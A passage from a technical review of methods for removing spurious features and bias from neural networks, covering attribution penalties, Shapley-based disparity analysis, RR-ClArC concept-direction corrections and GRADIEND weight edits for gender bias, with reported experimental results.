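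Liu and Avci also used the loss to increase attributions, setting a target of 1 for a list of toxic words. With 5% of the training data, the average attribution of "moron" rose from 0.002 to 0.462, and the classifier became more accurate. This advantage shrank with more training data. Ross and colleagues had avoided rewarding large gradients because nobody knows how large they should be. Attributions have a more natural scale because completeness makes them sum to a change in probability.

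### Contributions of groups of inputs

*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) penalizes a measure called contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's activations into a part β from a chosen group of inputs and a part γ from everything else. At the input, β contains the group's values and γ contains the rest. A linear layer can process the two parts separately, but a nonlinear function such as ReLU needs a rule for dividing its output between them. At the last layer, β is the group's contribution to the score, and the penalty is the distance between β and a target, usually zero.

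The network computes β during the forward pass, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation. If the early layers are frozen, their gradients don't have to be computed. Rieger and colleagues estimate that even the simplest gradient penalties more than double training memory, while their penalty adds a small constant amount.

To test the penalty on named words, researchers planted a spurious link in a set of film reviews, using "he" and "she" to mark the two classes. On test sentences containing these pronouns, an ordinary network was 64.2% accurate, and a network trained with the penalty was 78.0% accurate. When the planted words were "the" and "a", the penalty raised accuracy from 57.8% to 68.2%.

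Contextual decomposition can also separate the contributions of single inputs from those of their combinations. Rieger and colleagues gave each handwritten digit its own colour in the training images, then inverted the colours in the test images. A single pixel shows a digit's colour but not its shape, so they penalised the contributions of single pixels. Test accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, which is still low but above the 10% expected from guessing. The 2017 gradient penalty left accuracy at 0.2%. A penalty on expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines, raised it to 10.0%, but only by making the network give the same answer for every image.

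The simpler 2017 penalty worked just as well for a feature with a fixed location. On Decoy MNIST, where the clue is a grey square in a corner, it reached 99.0% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for contextual decomposition.

The benefit on the ISIC skin images was small. On test images without coloured patches, AUC was 0.87 after ordinary training and 0.89 with the penalty. Training without the patched images gave 0.88, so the penalty was only slightly better than discarding those images. The 2017 penalty reduced AUC to 0.75, but this comparison is weak because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and prevented a wide search for good settings.

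Contextual decomposition is therefore most useful when memory is limited, or when the unwanted influence comes from single inputs and the legitimate influence from combinations of them. However, it needs a separate rule for each type of layer. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), which proposed expected gradients, warns that this may make the method difficult or impossible to use on networks with attention. Integrated gradients need only a differentiable network.

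### Features that are not inputs

Both kinds of attribution require the unwanted feature to be an input or a group of inputs. *Beyond Debiasing* (Blunk, Penzel and colleagues, 2023) also uses a measure without this requirement, which tests whether the prediction depends statistically on the feature among examples with the same true label. The training data must include the feature's value for every example, but the network doesn't need to receive it as an input. The measure could therefore apply to a patient's sex or to the hospital that took an X-ray.

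This changes the aim of the correction from invariance to equalized odds. The penalty can detect proxies, because a prediction that depends on a proxy usually depends statistically on the feature too. But it can also penalize legitimate evidence. If one hospital's pneumonia patients have more severe disease, a network that correctly gives severe cases higher scores will, on average, score them higher than other pneumonia patients.

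Blunk and colleagues tested the measure on digits coloured red or green. The network had to distinguish digits below 5 from the others, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. In training, colour matched the label 80% of the time, so it predicted the label better than shape did. In the test set, colour matched only half the time. Penalising the dependence on colour raised test accuracy from 0.58 to 0.70. Because of the flipped labels, a network that relied on shape alone could reach at most about 0.75, so the penalty achieved most of the possible gain.

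Their loss can also encourage features:

total loss = task loss + λ · (Σ over discouraged features of |cᵢ| − Σ over encouraged features of |cᵢ|)

where cᵢ measures the influence of feature i. Encouragement failed badly when they measured influence by contextual decomposition. On a simple regression problem, the error was close to zero without the extra term, 45.5 at λ = 0.01 and more than nine million at λ = 1. A contribution of this kind has no upper limit, so the network can keep lowering the loss by making the contribution larger. A dependence measure that cannot exceed 1 kept the error at 0.005 for λ = 1. Blunk and colleagues found the results very sensitive to λ in general.

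### When the influence moves to a proxy

Tabular data often contain several columns with nearly the same information, which can make a penalty on one of them ineffective. In the worked example of the previous section, training without a penalty gave a weight of 0.167 to the legitimate input x₁ and 0.667 to the spurious input x₂. If we add a third column x₃ that is an exact copy of x₂ and penalize w₂² as before, the predictions depend on w₂ and w₃ only through their sum, so training can move the entire weight of 0.667 from x₂ to x₃. The penalty is then zero, the task loss is still at its minimum of 0.167, and the predictions are the same as without the penalty.

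This happens for any λ above zero, and integrated gradients don't prevent it. With a baseline of zero, the attribution of x₂ in a linear model is w₂x₂, which is zero once the weight has moved.

Penalising both columns with λ(w₂² + w₃²) helps, but the model can halve this penalty without changing its predictions by splitting the weight equally between the copies. At λ = 1 the combined weight is 0.4, compared with 0.286 when x₂ had no copy. Penalising (w₂ + w₃)², the squared effect of the two columns together, brings the combined weight back to 0.286. Contextual decomposition can measure the contribution of such a group, but somebody has to know that x₃ belongs in it.

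Researchers therefore need evidence of success other than the measure they penalised. In *Neural Networks Bias Mitigation Through Fuzzy Logic and Saliency Maps*, Shah, Ciucci and colleagues (2025) penalised the gradients for race, gender and disability in a network with ten hidden units that classified simulated job applicants. They judged the correction by how far the gradients for skill, experience and education exceeded those for the three sensitive attributes. This difference grew, but the loss trained the network to do nearly that, so the increase is weak evidence that applicants received fairer decisions.

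In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) checked how penalizing a protected attribute changed a network's decisions. The network used the Adult census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex has only two values in these data, so they penalized the change in the output when sex is switched, instead of a gradient. Retraining removed the output's direct dependence on sex, but more than 98% of the predictions on the test set stayed the same. The difference between the sexes in the rate of high-income predictions fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

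### Attributing a disparity to the inputs

Begley and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which inputs the model was using in place of sex. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its players. In a model, the players are the inputs. The value v(S) of a set S of inputs is the model's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest take values from other examples. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in v when that input joins the set, taken over all the orders in which the inputs could join. The number of orders grows so fast with the number of inputs that programs have to estimate this average from a sample.

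Ordinary Shapley values divide up a prediction. Begley and colleagues replaced the output f(x) with

f(x)/p(0) for members of group 0, and −f(x)/p(1) for members of group 1

where p(0) and p(1) are the two groups' shares of the data. The average of this quantity over all examples is the average output in group 0 minus the average output in group 1. The Shapley values, averaged over the data, therefore add up to the demographic parity gap, and each one states how much its input contributes to that gap. With different weights, the same construction works for equalized odds, or for a version of demographic parity that permits differences explained by chosen variables.

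After the penalty on sex was applied, the Shapley value of sex was zero, but those of marital status and relationship (a person's role in the household) had risen. This suggests that the network had switched to proxies for sex. As in Mervič's experiment, the small change in the predictions would not have been enough to reveal this switch.

More generally, retraining can suppress the reported importance of a protected attribute while hardly changing a model's outputs. Begley and colleagues reply that a developer can hide one input's contribution to the disparity between two groups, but cannot reduce the sum of all the inputs' contributions without reducing the disparity. In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two groups' averages for that input. In the example with the copy, the penalty moves the contribution of x₂ to x₃ and leaves the sum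 unchanged.

The reply is correct because the sum is the disparity, so a penalty on the sum would be an ordinary penalty on demographic disparity. The Shapley values would only add an account of where the disparity comes from. Begley and colleagues used them for measurement. To correct the disparity, they froze the original network and trained a second one to adjust its output, using existing algorithms for fair training. On the Adult data, this was about as accurate as training a fair network from scratch, and in some settings it was more stable. When they required a gap in equalized odds of at most 0.01, one of the algorithms reached 83.5% accuracy when used to train the adjustment, but only 75.4% when used to train a network from scratch, because that network gave everyone the same prediction.

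In the network corrected for demographic parity, the effects of sex and relationship on the gap almost exactly cancelled those of marital status and the other inputs. The corrected network achieved nearly equal outcomes by using sex, so its predictions still depended on sex.

Rieger and colleagues used a protected attribute, race, in a similar way on COMPAS, a set of records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained the network to give race and its interactions more importance. Among people who did not reoffend, the share wrongly classed as high-risk fell from 47% to 39% for black defendants and from 22% to 20% for white defendants. When they hid race from the network, the shares were 44% and 23%. The standard deviations are up to four percentage points over five runs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a penalty that suppresses the use of race would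 push the network in the opposite direction, so a developer has to choose between invariance to race and more equal error rates before setting the penalty's target.

### Preserving the influence of permitted inputs

A loss meant to make the network invariant to a protected attribute also has to deal with the attribute's proxies. Du and colleagues try to suppress all the proxies without having to list them. They first train a "teacher" network to predict the protected attribute, and then make it predict the label from that information alone. Its integrated gradients show which inputs reveal the attribute. They then train a "student" network on the real task with a penalty on the inner product of its attributions and the teacher's, which is large when both networks rely on the same inputs. An additional loss trains the student in combination with the teacher, so that the student learns mainly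 what the teacher cannot predict.

On a set of medical records, correcting for race raised the rate of favourable predictions for non-white patients from 86% to 95% of the rate for white patients, and lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 84.6%. It also increased the gap in error rates between men and women from 0.076 to 0.095. Adding a second teacher for gender reduced that gap to 0.036, with an accuracy of 84.2%.

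Attributions on tabular data can be negative. The loss as printed continues to fall when the inner product drops below zero, so the student can lower it by reversing an input's effect instead of removing it. The penalty also does not distinguish a proxy from a relevant input that happens to be correlated with the protected attribute.

*Towards Explainable and Fair Supervised Learning* takes the opposite approach to relevant inputs. It sets out to remove the influence of the protected attribute while keeping the influence of every other input as it was, the requirement that Grabowicz and colleagues also state. Training starts with a model that doesn't receive the protected attribute. Further training then minimizes

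Σᵢ average over x of (sᵢ(x) − ŝᵢ(x))²

where sᵢ is the Shapley value of permitted input i in the original decision process, averaged over the protected attribute, and ŝᵢ is its value in the new model. Another version compares the average change in the output when input i changes from one value to another.

In the earlier loan example, the clerks ignored the zip code, but a model trained without race gives it a weight of −r. The preservation loss penalizes the squared difference between the model's weights and the clerks', so minimizing it returns the zip code's weight to zero. The model then fits the past decisions less well, but it no longer uses the zip code as a stand-in for race.

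Experiments with simulated data gave the same result. As the correlation between a permitted input and the protected attribute increased, dropping the attribute made the permitted input more influential, while both versions of the loss kept its influence constant. Both versions also produced smaller disparities between groups than dropping the attribute did, although the loss doesn't target those disparities. On COMPAS data with extra racial bias added, the loss preserved the influence of age and the number of prior offences, the two inputs most correlated with race. Most of the competing fairness methods achieved smaller disparities, but they used race, changed the influence of at least one of these inputs, or lost considerably more accuracy.

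All of these models were logistic regressions, so the experiments don't show how well the loss works in deep networks. The loss also needs a reliable estimate of each input's original influence. If a permitted column is an exact copy of the protected attribute, the data cannot show how much each one influenced the original decisions. If the clerks had used the zip code because it revealed race, the loss would preserve that use too.

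## Penalising sensitivity along a concept direction

A feature that no mask can isolate, such as the extra brightness of one scanner's X-rays, may be easier to isolate inside the network. If the brightness shifts the activations in roughly the same direction in every image, a single concept direction h can represent it. Training can then penalise the derivative of the output along h instead of with respect to marked pixels.

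Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, developed this penalty under the name RR-ClArC. ClArC stands for Class Artifact Compensation, the framework to which the two corrections by Anders and colleagues belong, and RR stands for "right reason". The penalty is

R(θ) = (∇ₐf · h)²

where ∇ₐf is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations a(x) of a chosen layer. The inner product ∇ₐf · h is the derivative along h. Annotators only have to state whether an image contains the feature, not where it is.

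### How the correction works

The developer chooses a layer, collects its activations for labelled images with and without the feature, and computes h from them. The developer then freezes the weights of that layer and every layer before it, and fine-tunes the remaining layers on the task loss plus λR. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned for ten passes through the data.

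If the remaining layers are linear and the feature shifts the activations by exactly h, then adding the feature changes the output by ∇ₐf · h, and R is the square of that change. With nonlinear layers, the derivative describes only the effect of a small step along h. If the response to the feature has levelled off, this penalty can therefore be small even though the feature affects the output, as can a penalty on the input gradient.

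Freezing the earlier layers keeps the unwanted feature in the direction h. Suppose the chosen layer has two activations, a = (t, s), where t is the unwanted feature and s is legitimate evidence, and the output is their sum. Then h = (1, 0), the derivative along h is 1, and training has to reduce the weight on t to lower the penalty. If the earlier layers could change, training could instead turn the activations into (0, s + t) and use only the second. The output would still be s + t, even though the derivative along h would be zero.

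Freezing also limits what the correction can achieve. If the frozen activations mix the feature with legitimate evidence, the later layers can't separate the two, and the correction may suppress both. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a developer could unfreeze the network afterwards and train it further on clean data. They leave open how to choose the best layer.

The penalty strength λ needs tuning for each network. On the bone-age and face images described below, the best λ ranged from 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹¹. Accuracy on images containing the feature rose with λ up to a point and then fell. R grows with the square of the length of h, so a λ that suits one network is a poor guide to the right value for another.

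### Estimating the direction

Researchers usually set h to a CAV, the weight vector of a linear classifier. The CAV is the direction that best separates the activations of the two sets of images, and it may differ from the direction in which the feature shifts the activations.

Suppose the activations are

a = t·(1, 0) + n·(1, 1)

where t is the feature and n is noise, or some other property that varies between images. Adding the feature moves the activations along (1, 0). But a classifier with weights (1, −1) computes t + n − n = t and separates the sets perfectly, while one with weights (1, 0) computes t + n and makes mistakes. The best classifier therefore points along (1, −1). Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, derive this effect for logistic regression and for support vector machines, the classifiers that researchers most often use for this purpose.

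If the direction is wrong, the penalty can overlook a model that depends on the feature and penalise one that doesn't. A model that adds the two activations has gradient (1, 1), so its derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 1 = 0 and its penalty is zero, even though adding the feature raises its output by 1. A model that outputs only the second activation, n, doesn't depend on the feature, but its penalty is 1.

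Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and the feature's label:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

where t is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others, and the bars denote averages. With two label values, this points in the same direction as the difference between the average activations of the two sets. In the example it gives (1, 0), because n averages out.

It averages out only if n has the same mean in both sets. If n is 0.5 higher on average in images with the feature, the difference of means is (1.5, 0.5). This can easily happen with a spurious feature, because the feature correlates with the label. For example, comparing X-rays with and without a hospital marking would partly compare sick patients with healthy ones. Dreyer and colleagues reduced this problem by taking both sets from the same class, such as melanoma images with and without the artefact.

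They checked the directions by adding an artefact to each image and measuring how the activations changed. In VGG-16, a convolutional network, the cosine similarity between h and the average change was over 0.9 for the covariance estimate on all three datasets they tested. It was below 0.6 for the classifier directions. (A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.)

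A concept direction can match the average change in activations without matching the change in each image. Suppose a feature shifts the activations by (1, 1) in half of the images and by (1, −1) in the other half, so the average shift is (1, 0). A model whose output equals the second activation then has zero penalty, although adding the feature moves its output up or down by 1 in every image. Dreyer and colleagues found that the direction was less similar to the changes in individual images than to the average change, partly because some artefacts are barely visible, such as a black timestamp on a dark background.

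In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) measured the similarity image by image for light reflections in skin photographs. The covariance direction's average similarity to the true change was 0.47 with ordinary labelled images and 0.62 with pairs of images that differed only in an inserted reflection. The classifier directions were at about 0.33 in both cases.

Heatmaps are a poor way to check h. Dreyer and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions that contribute to the activation along h. On the three datasets with inserted artefacts, the maps highlighted the artefact equally well for every kind of direction, including those that pointed well away from the true change.

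Better directions usually make the correction more effective, but they can reduce accuracy on clean images more. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues corrected a ResNet-18 network that had learned to associate an inserted timestamp with melanoma. On test images with the timestamp, accuracy was 54% without the penalty, 59% with the direction from a support vector machine and 73% with the covariance direction. On clean images, accuracy was 84%, 82% and 76%, respectively. When the artefact was extra brightness in hand X-rays, the direction from logistic regression did better than the covariance direction, with 74% accuracy on bright images against 67%.

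For plasters, a real artefact in skin photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy on affected images stayed at 79% whichever direction was used. The network originally lost only five points on these images, so there was little reliance on plasters to remove. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 82% to 79% with the covariance direction.

### Comparison with masks, projection and augmentation

Dreyer and colleagues compared RR-ClArC with the 2017 mask penalty and with two older ClArC methods. Both of the older methods replace the activations a(x) with a(x) + γ(x)h, where γ(x) depends on the image. A-ClArC does this during fine-tuning and gives every image as much of the feature as an average image that contains it. P-ClArC is a projection at test time, which gives every image only as much activation along h as an average image without the feature. If v is h scaled to length 1 and z is the average activation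 of images without the feature, P-ClArC computes

a′ = a − v·(v · (a − z))

One test used ISIC photographs of skin lesions. The researchers hid a text message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in 8% of the melanoma images. The message was almost invisible and spread over the whole image. In the biased test set, every image contained the message, whatever the diagnosis.

The table also gives the TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score, which is the share of images containing the feature for which ∇ₐf · h is positive. Moving along h almost always raises the class score when the TCAV score is near 1, and almost always lowers it when the TCAV score is near 0. Researchers take a TCAV score of 0.5 to mean that the feature has no consistent effect. The last column gives the average size of ∇ₐf · h as a percentage of its size in the uncorrected network.

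| Correction (VGG-16, skin lesions) | Clean accuracy, % | Biased accuracy, % | TCAV score | Sensitivity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 34.9 | 0.84 | 100 |
| Mask penalty | 76.7 | 42.8 | 0.72 | 72 |
| P-ClArC | 75.1 | 49.0 | 0.77 | 78 |
| A-ClArC | 75.2 | 49.5 | 0.65 | 58 |
| RR-ClArC | 74.3 | 57.0 | 0.49 | 3 |

RR-ClArC recovered the most accuracy on biased images but lost about two points on clean ones. Its near-zero sensitivity is less informative, because the researchers measured it along the same direction they had penalized. Accuracy remained 17 points lower on biased images than on clean ones, so the message still affected predictions in ways that the derivative along h doesn't capture.

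The mask penalty was at a disadvantage here because its masks had to cover the entire image. On photographs with a timestamp, where masks could be precise, the penalty raised VGG-16's accuracy on biased images from 43.5% to 49.6%, while RR-ClArC raised it to 62.6%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, ResNet-18 had learned that people wearing collars are rarely blond. The two methods worked about equally well there, raising accuracy on portraits with collars from 58.3% to 74.7% with masks and 75.3% with RR-ClArC, with a standard error of 2.8 points for each.

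Projection sometimes matched RR-ClArC without further training. On the timestamped photographs, it also brought VGG-16 to 62.6%. In other cases it sharply reduced accuracy on clean images, from 84.2% to 19.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on skin images and from 93.7% to 56.6% for VGG-16 on portraits.

The TCAV score can mislead because it ignores the size of the derivative. After RR-ClArC corrected ResNet-18 on the skin images, the score was 0.76, which suggests that the model still clearly relied on the concept, yet the average sensitivity was about 1% of its original value. When A-ClArC corrected VGG-16 on the portraits, the score moved closer to the ideal, from 0.37 to 0.44, but the average sensitivity rose slightly.

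### Losses on clean images and training time

The loss of clean accuracy varied widely between networks and datasets. In the bone-age data, the task is to estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, and the artefact is extra brightness in images from one age group.

| RR-ClArC correction | Clean accuracy before, % | Clean after, % | Biased before, % | Biased after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, VGG-16 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 49.8 | 77.7 |
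| Bone age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 46.3 | 74.2 |
| Skin lesions, ResNet-18 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 56.8 | 71.2 |
| Skin lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 62.9 | 75.6 |
| Timestamps, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 70.8 |
| Collars, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 | 92.0 | 58.3 | 77.6 |

Dreyer and colleagues expect such losses when the layer represents the unwanted feature partly along the same directions as useful ones. Whether a loss of four or five points is acceptable depends on how often the feature is misleading in use. For EfficientNet-B0 on the skin images, the correction raises accuracy by 12.7 points on biased images and lowers it by 5.5 on clean ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of images are like those in the biased test set.

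The portrait result for EfficientNet-B0 also shows why a low penalty is not enough. After correction, the average sensitivity along h was zero to two decimal places, but layer-wise relevance propagation, a separate attribution method, still assigned 21.3% of the total relevance to the collar, down from 26.1%. Mask training reduced this share to 14.3%.

These 2023 results are for image classifiers, and only the collars were a natural bias. The researchers inserted the other artefacts and, for the timestamps, also relabelled a small number of images from other classes to strengthen the network's reliance on them. Anders and colleagues note that natural artefacts almost always appear next to legitimate evidence for the class, so they influence predictions much less than triggers planted with false labels. The gains may therefore be smaller for natural artefacts, as they were for the plasters.

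RR-ClArC adds less training time than a mask penalty because it computes the gradient only back to the chosen layer, not to the input. For VGG-16, averaged over the four datasets, RR-ClArC added about 20% to the training time and the mask penalty added 73%. On the skin images alone, RR-ClArC added 3% and the mask penalty added 99%. For EfficientNet-B0, training took more than eight times as long on average with the mask penalty, while RR-ClArC added about 15%.

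### Correcting one class and leaving the others

A feature can be spurious for one class and legitimate for another. In the timestamp experiment, the network learned to associate timestamps with the tench, a fish, but digits are still useful evidence for a digital clock.

RR-ClArC can restrict the penalty to chosen classes. With several classes, the penalty becomes

R(θ) = (Σₖ mₖ · ∇ₐfₖ · h)²

where fₖ is the score of class k and the developer sets mₖ. Setting m to 1 for the tench and 0 for every other class penalizes only the tench score. This works because the penalty uses raw class scores. The 2017 mask penalty used log probabilities, each of which depends on the scores of all classes.

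To correct every class, Dreyer and colleagues randomly set each mₖ to 1 or −1 for each image. If every mₖ were 1, opposite effects could cancel. For example, if the feature raises one class score by 1 and lowers another by 1, their sum doesn't change and the penalty is zero. With random signs, the penalty is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, so it averages 2. In general, the average is the sum of the squared effects on all classes, which is zero only if every effect is zero. Random signs also gave slightly better results in practice.

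The researchers tested the restricted penalty on the 20 classes whose scores rose most when they added a timestamp, including digital clocks, web sites and odometers. In VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly reduced accuracy on clean images of these classes. RR-ClArC did too when it penalized every class, but accuracy hardly changed when it penalized only the tench score. In ResNet-18, by contrast, P-ClArC improved accuracy on these classes. P-ClArC sets the activation along h to a fixed level, so it can add some of the feature to images that have little of it.

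A restricted penalty doesn't make the whole prediction invariant. Adding a timestamp to a photograph of a tench can still raise the score for a digital clock, and the network may then predict the wrong class even though the tench score stays the same.

### Medical images

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied the ClArC methods to skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. For ResNet-50, a larger convolutional network, they added a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view to melanoma images and a timestamp to images of digestive disease, and they brightened X-rays of enlarged hearts. They report that every method improved accuracy on images with the artefact.

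On clean images, RR-ClArC reached accuracies of 86%, 97% and 82% on the three tasks, and P-ClArC 82%, 83% and 72%. RR-ClArC's TCAV scores were also within 0.07 of the ideal 0.5 on all three. However, RR-ClArC left 34% of the relevance on the timestamp and P-ClArC only 18%, even though P-ClArC's TCAV score for the timestamp was further from 0.5. Which method appears to have removed more of the timestamp's influence therefore depends on the measure used.

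Pahde and colleagues also used h to find more images with the feature. They ranked images by the inner product h · a(x), inspected those at the top, corrected their labels and computed h again. They found rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays that earlier annotators had missed. They computed h for this search with support vector machines, because detecting a feature requires a direction that separates images with the feature from those without it. A developer may therefore need one direction to find the images and another to correct the network.

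The choice of layer mattered here too. Later layers could identify X-rays with pacemakers, but earlier ones could not. The best layer for finding affected images was not always the best for locating the artefact within them. Heatmaps computed from h can serve as automatic masks, but for the microscope artefact they mainly covered the border of the circle instead of the whole dark area.

### Correcting only when the feature is present

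Projection changes the activations of every image, including those without the unwanted feature. Bareeva and colleagues found that activation along h varies considerably among these clean images. Photographs of pale skin or white patches, for example, strongly activated the direction for light reflections. Removing that direction can therefore remove evidence about the lesion. Projection would do little harm if all clean images had the same activation along h.

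The R-ClArC method applies the projection only under certain conditions. The network first makes an ordinary prediction. If the predicted class is associated with the artefact in the training data, and a separate classifier detects the artefact in the image, the later layers run again with the artefact's direction suppressed. A developer can also use either condition alone.

Bareeva and colleagues tested this on skin photographs with natural artefacts, namely reflections, plasters and skin markers. They measured accuracy on clean photographs and on a second test set in which they had added a reflection to every photograph. The conditional version in the table uses both conditions.

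| Network | Test images | No correction, % | Projection always, % | Conditional projection, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16 | clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 79.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 84.4 |
| ResNet-18 | with reflections | 50.1 | 45.1 | 50.3 |
| VGG-16 | with reflections | 20.1 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | with reflections | 57.9 | 51.7 | 63.0 |

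The conditions preserved accuracy on clean images almost completely, but they also prevented much of the correction. In VGG-16, constant projection raised accuracy on images with reflections by almost 37 points, while conditional projection raised it by only seven. Bareeva and colleagues explain that the conditions sometimes fail to trigger when they should. Using the predicted class alone as the condition gave VGG-16 47.7% accuracy on images with reflections and 78.2% on clean ones, which may be a better compromise.

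Conditional projection becomes more important as the number of artefacts grows. In a test with synthetic birds, the researchers suppressed ten artefacts at once. VGG-16's accuracy on clean images fell from 91.8% to 4.6% under constant projection but stayed at 91.8% under conditional projection. When the conditions are met, however, the projection can still remove useful evidence from the image.

Another approach is to separate the concept directions. Beards and neckties often appear together in portraits of men, so their estimated directions are similar, and suppressing one also affects the other. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adjusts a set of directions with a loss that penalizes overlap between them while aiming to keep each one accurate. In tests on portraits and synthetic birds, suppressing a shortcut along an adjusted direction did less harm to correlated features. The two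 aims can conflict because the directions in which two features actually move the activations may not be perpendicular.

All of these methods need labelled examples of the unwanted feature. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a way to identify the feature without labels during fine-tuning. It assumes that the feature and the task were unrelated in the broad pretraining data. Their link in the fine-tuning data is then improbable under the pretrained model and produces a larger gradient than the task does. A genuine relationship absent from the pretraining data could produce a large gradient for the same reason, so someone would still have to judge whether the feature is unwanted.

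## Finding the weights that carry a feature and changing them directly

When a penalty is added to the loss, gradient descent determines which weights change. Another approach is to first find out how the weights encode the unwanted feature, then edit them directly. Most research on this approach concerns language models, where the unwanted feature is usually a social stereotype, such as the assumption that a surgeon is a man.

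### How GRADIEND finds a direction in the weights

In *GRADIEND*, Drechsel and Herbold (2025) start from the gradients of a language model's training loss with respect to its weights, which show how the weights would have to change for the model to predict a particular word. For the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", they compute the gradient g₊ for the word that fits the name, "she", and the gradient g₋ for the alternative, "he". Both gradients also reflect the sentence's grammar and topic, so taking the difference g₊ − g₋ cancels much of what they share and leaves mainly what relates to gender.

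A second network then learns to predict this difference from g₊ alone, by way of a single number q:

q = tanh(wₑ · g₊ + bₑ)

prediction of g₊ − g₋ = q·w_d + b_d

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training minimizes the squared error of the prediction. The vectors wₑ, w_d and b_d each have one entry for every weight of the language model outside its final prediction layer. The tanh function keeps q between −1 and 1. Since the decoder receives only q, training favours encoding in q whatever helps most to predict the difference. This is the gender of the fitting pronoun, because the difference roughly changes sign when the gender changes.

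For gender, Drechsel and Herbold used 27,031 sentences from novels. In each sentence, a first name and "he" or "she" were the only signs of gender. On test sentences, q was close to 1 for one pronoun and −1 for the other, with an average correlation of 0.978 across seven models. For words unrelated to gender, q mostly fell near zero, although training had included no such words. This suggests q represents a scale with a neutral middle.

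The scale is more general in some models than in others. In BERT and DistilBERT, q also separated pairs such as "woman" and "man", though less clearly. In RoBERTa, it responded almost only to "she" and "he". Training can also fail. On BERT-base, one of three runs had a correlation of 0.08, while the other two had 0.71. Drechsel and Herbold therefore train three encoders for gender and keep the best.

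### From one number to a weight update

To edit the model, they choose a value of q and a step size α and compute

new weights = old weights + α·(q·w_d + b_d)

A short calculation shows what the two vectors do. Suppose that q is exactly 1 for sentences with a female name and −1 for an equal number of sentences with a male name. Let D be the gradient for "she" minus the gradient for "he", with average D_F over the female sentences and D_M over the male ones. The decoder has to predict D for female sentences and −D for male ones, and the least-squares solution is

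w_d = ½(D_F + D_M) and b_d = ½(D_F − D_M)

Adding the gradient of a loss to the weights raises that loss, so a small positive multiple of w_d makes "she" less likely and "he" more likely on average, and a negative multiple does the opposite. A small positive multiple of b_d makes the pronoun that fits the name less likely relative to the other pronoun, averaged over both kinds of sentence. At q = 0 only b_d remains, so the edit weakens the link between name and pronoun without favouring either gender. This is why a value between the extremes should neutralize the feature. Setting q = 0 still changes the weights, and only α = 0 leaves them unchanged.

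Drechsel and Herbold choose q and α by trial. They edit the model with every combination of 15 values of q and 16 values of α, and score each of the 240 results by

language score × average of (1 − |P(F) − P(M)|)·(P(F) + P(M))

The language score measures how well the model predicts text without gendered words. P(F) and P(M) are the probabilities the model gives to female and male first names in a sentence such as "My friend, ___, loves taking care of babies". The average is over 500 such sentences. The last factor prevents a model from scoring well by giving almost no probability to any name.

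The best value of q was 0 only for BERT-base. For the other six models it ranged from −1 to 0.4. The midpoint is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the model's behaviour on the 500 sentences determines the actual edit.

A higher score doesn't guarantee that female and male names are equally probable on average. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2, the edit lowered the average probability of female names from 0.397 to 0.147 and raised that of male names from 0.399 to 0.587, yet the score increased from 0.021 to 0.035. The unedited model apparently gave female names a much higher probability in some sentences and male names a much higher probability in others. These differences lower the score but cancel out in the averages.

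### Bias and language ability after the edit

The seven models were BERT-base, BERT-large, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with three billion weights each. Drechsel and Herbold measured bias with StereoSet and SEAT. StereoSet gives the share of sentences in which a model prefers a stereotypical word to an anti-stereotypical one, so 50% is ideal. SEAT measures, for example, how much more closely a model's representations link stereotypically male professions to male names than to female names. The edit lowered BERT-base's StereoSet score only from 61.2% to 60.5%, but its SEAT score fell from 0.69 to 0.54.

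Because such measures often disagree, Drechsel and Herbold ranked all the corrections for each model and measure, scaled the ranks from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and averaged them. They also combined GRADIEND with iterative null-space projection (INLP), which removes from the activations directions that reveal gender. In the table, the StereoSet language score is the share of sentences in which the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one, and GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language tasks. The last three columns give changes in points.

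| Correction for gender | Average rank | StereoSet language score | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | – | – | – |
| GRADIEND, balanced | 0.46 | −0.73 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.10 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
| GRADIEND, balanced, with INLP | 0.88 | −0.39 | −0.47 | −1.72 |
| GRADIEND, biased towards women | 0.36 | −0.75 | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| GRADIEND, biased towards men | 0.32 | −0.33 | +0.94 | −0.35 |

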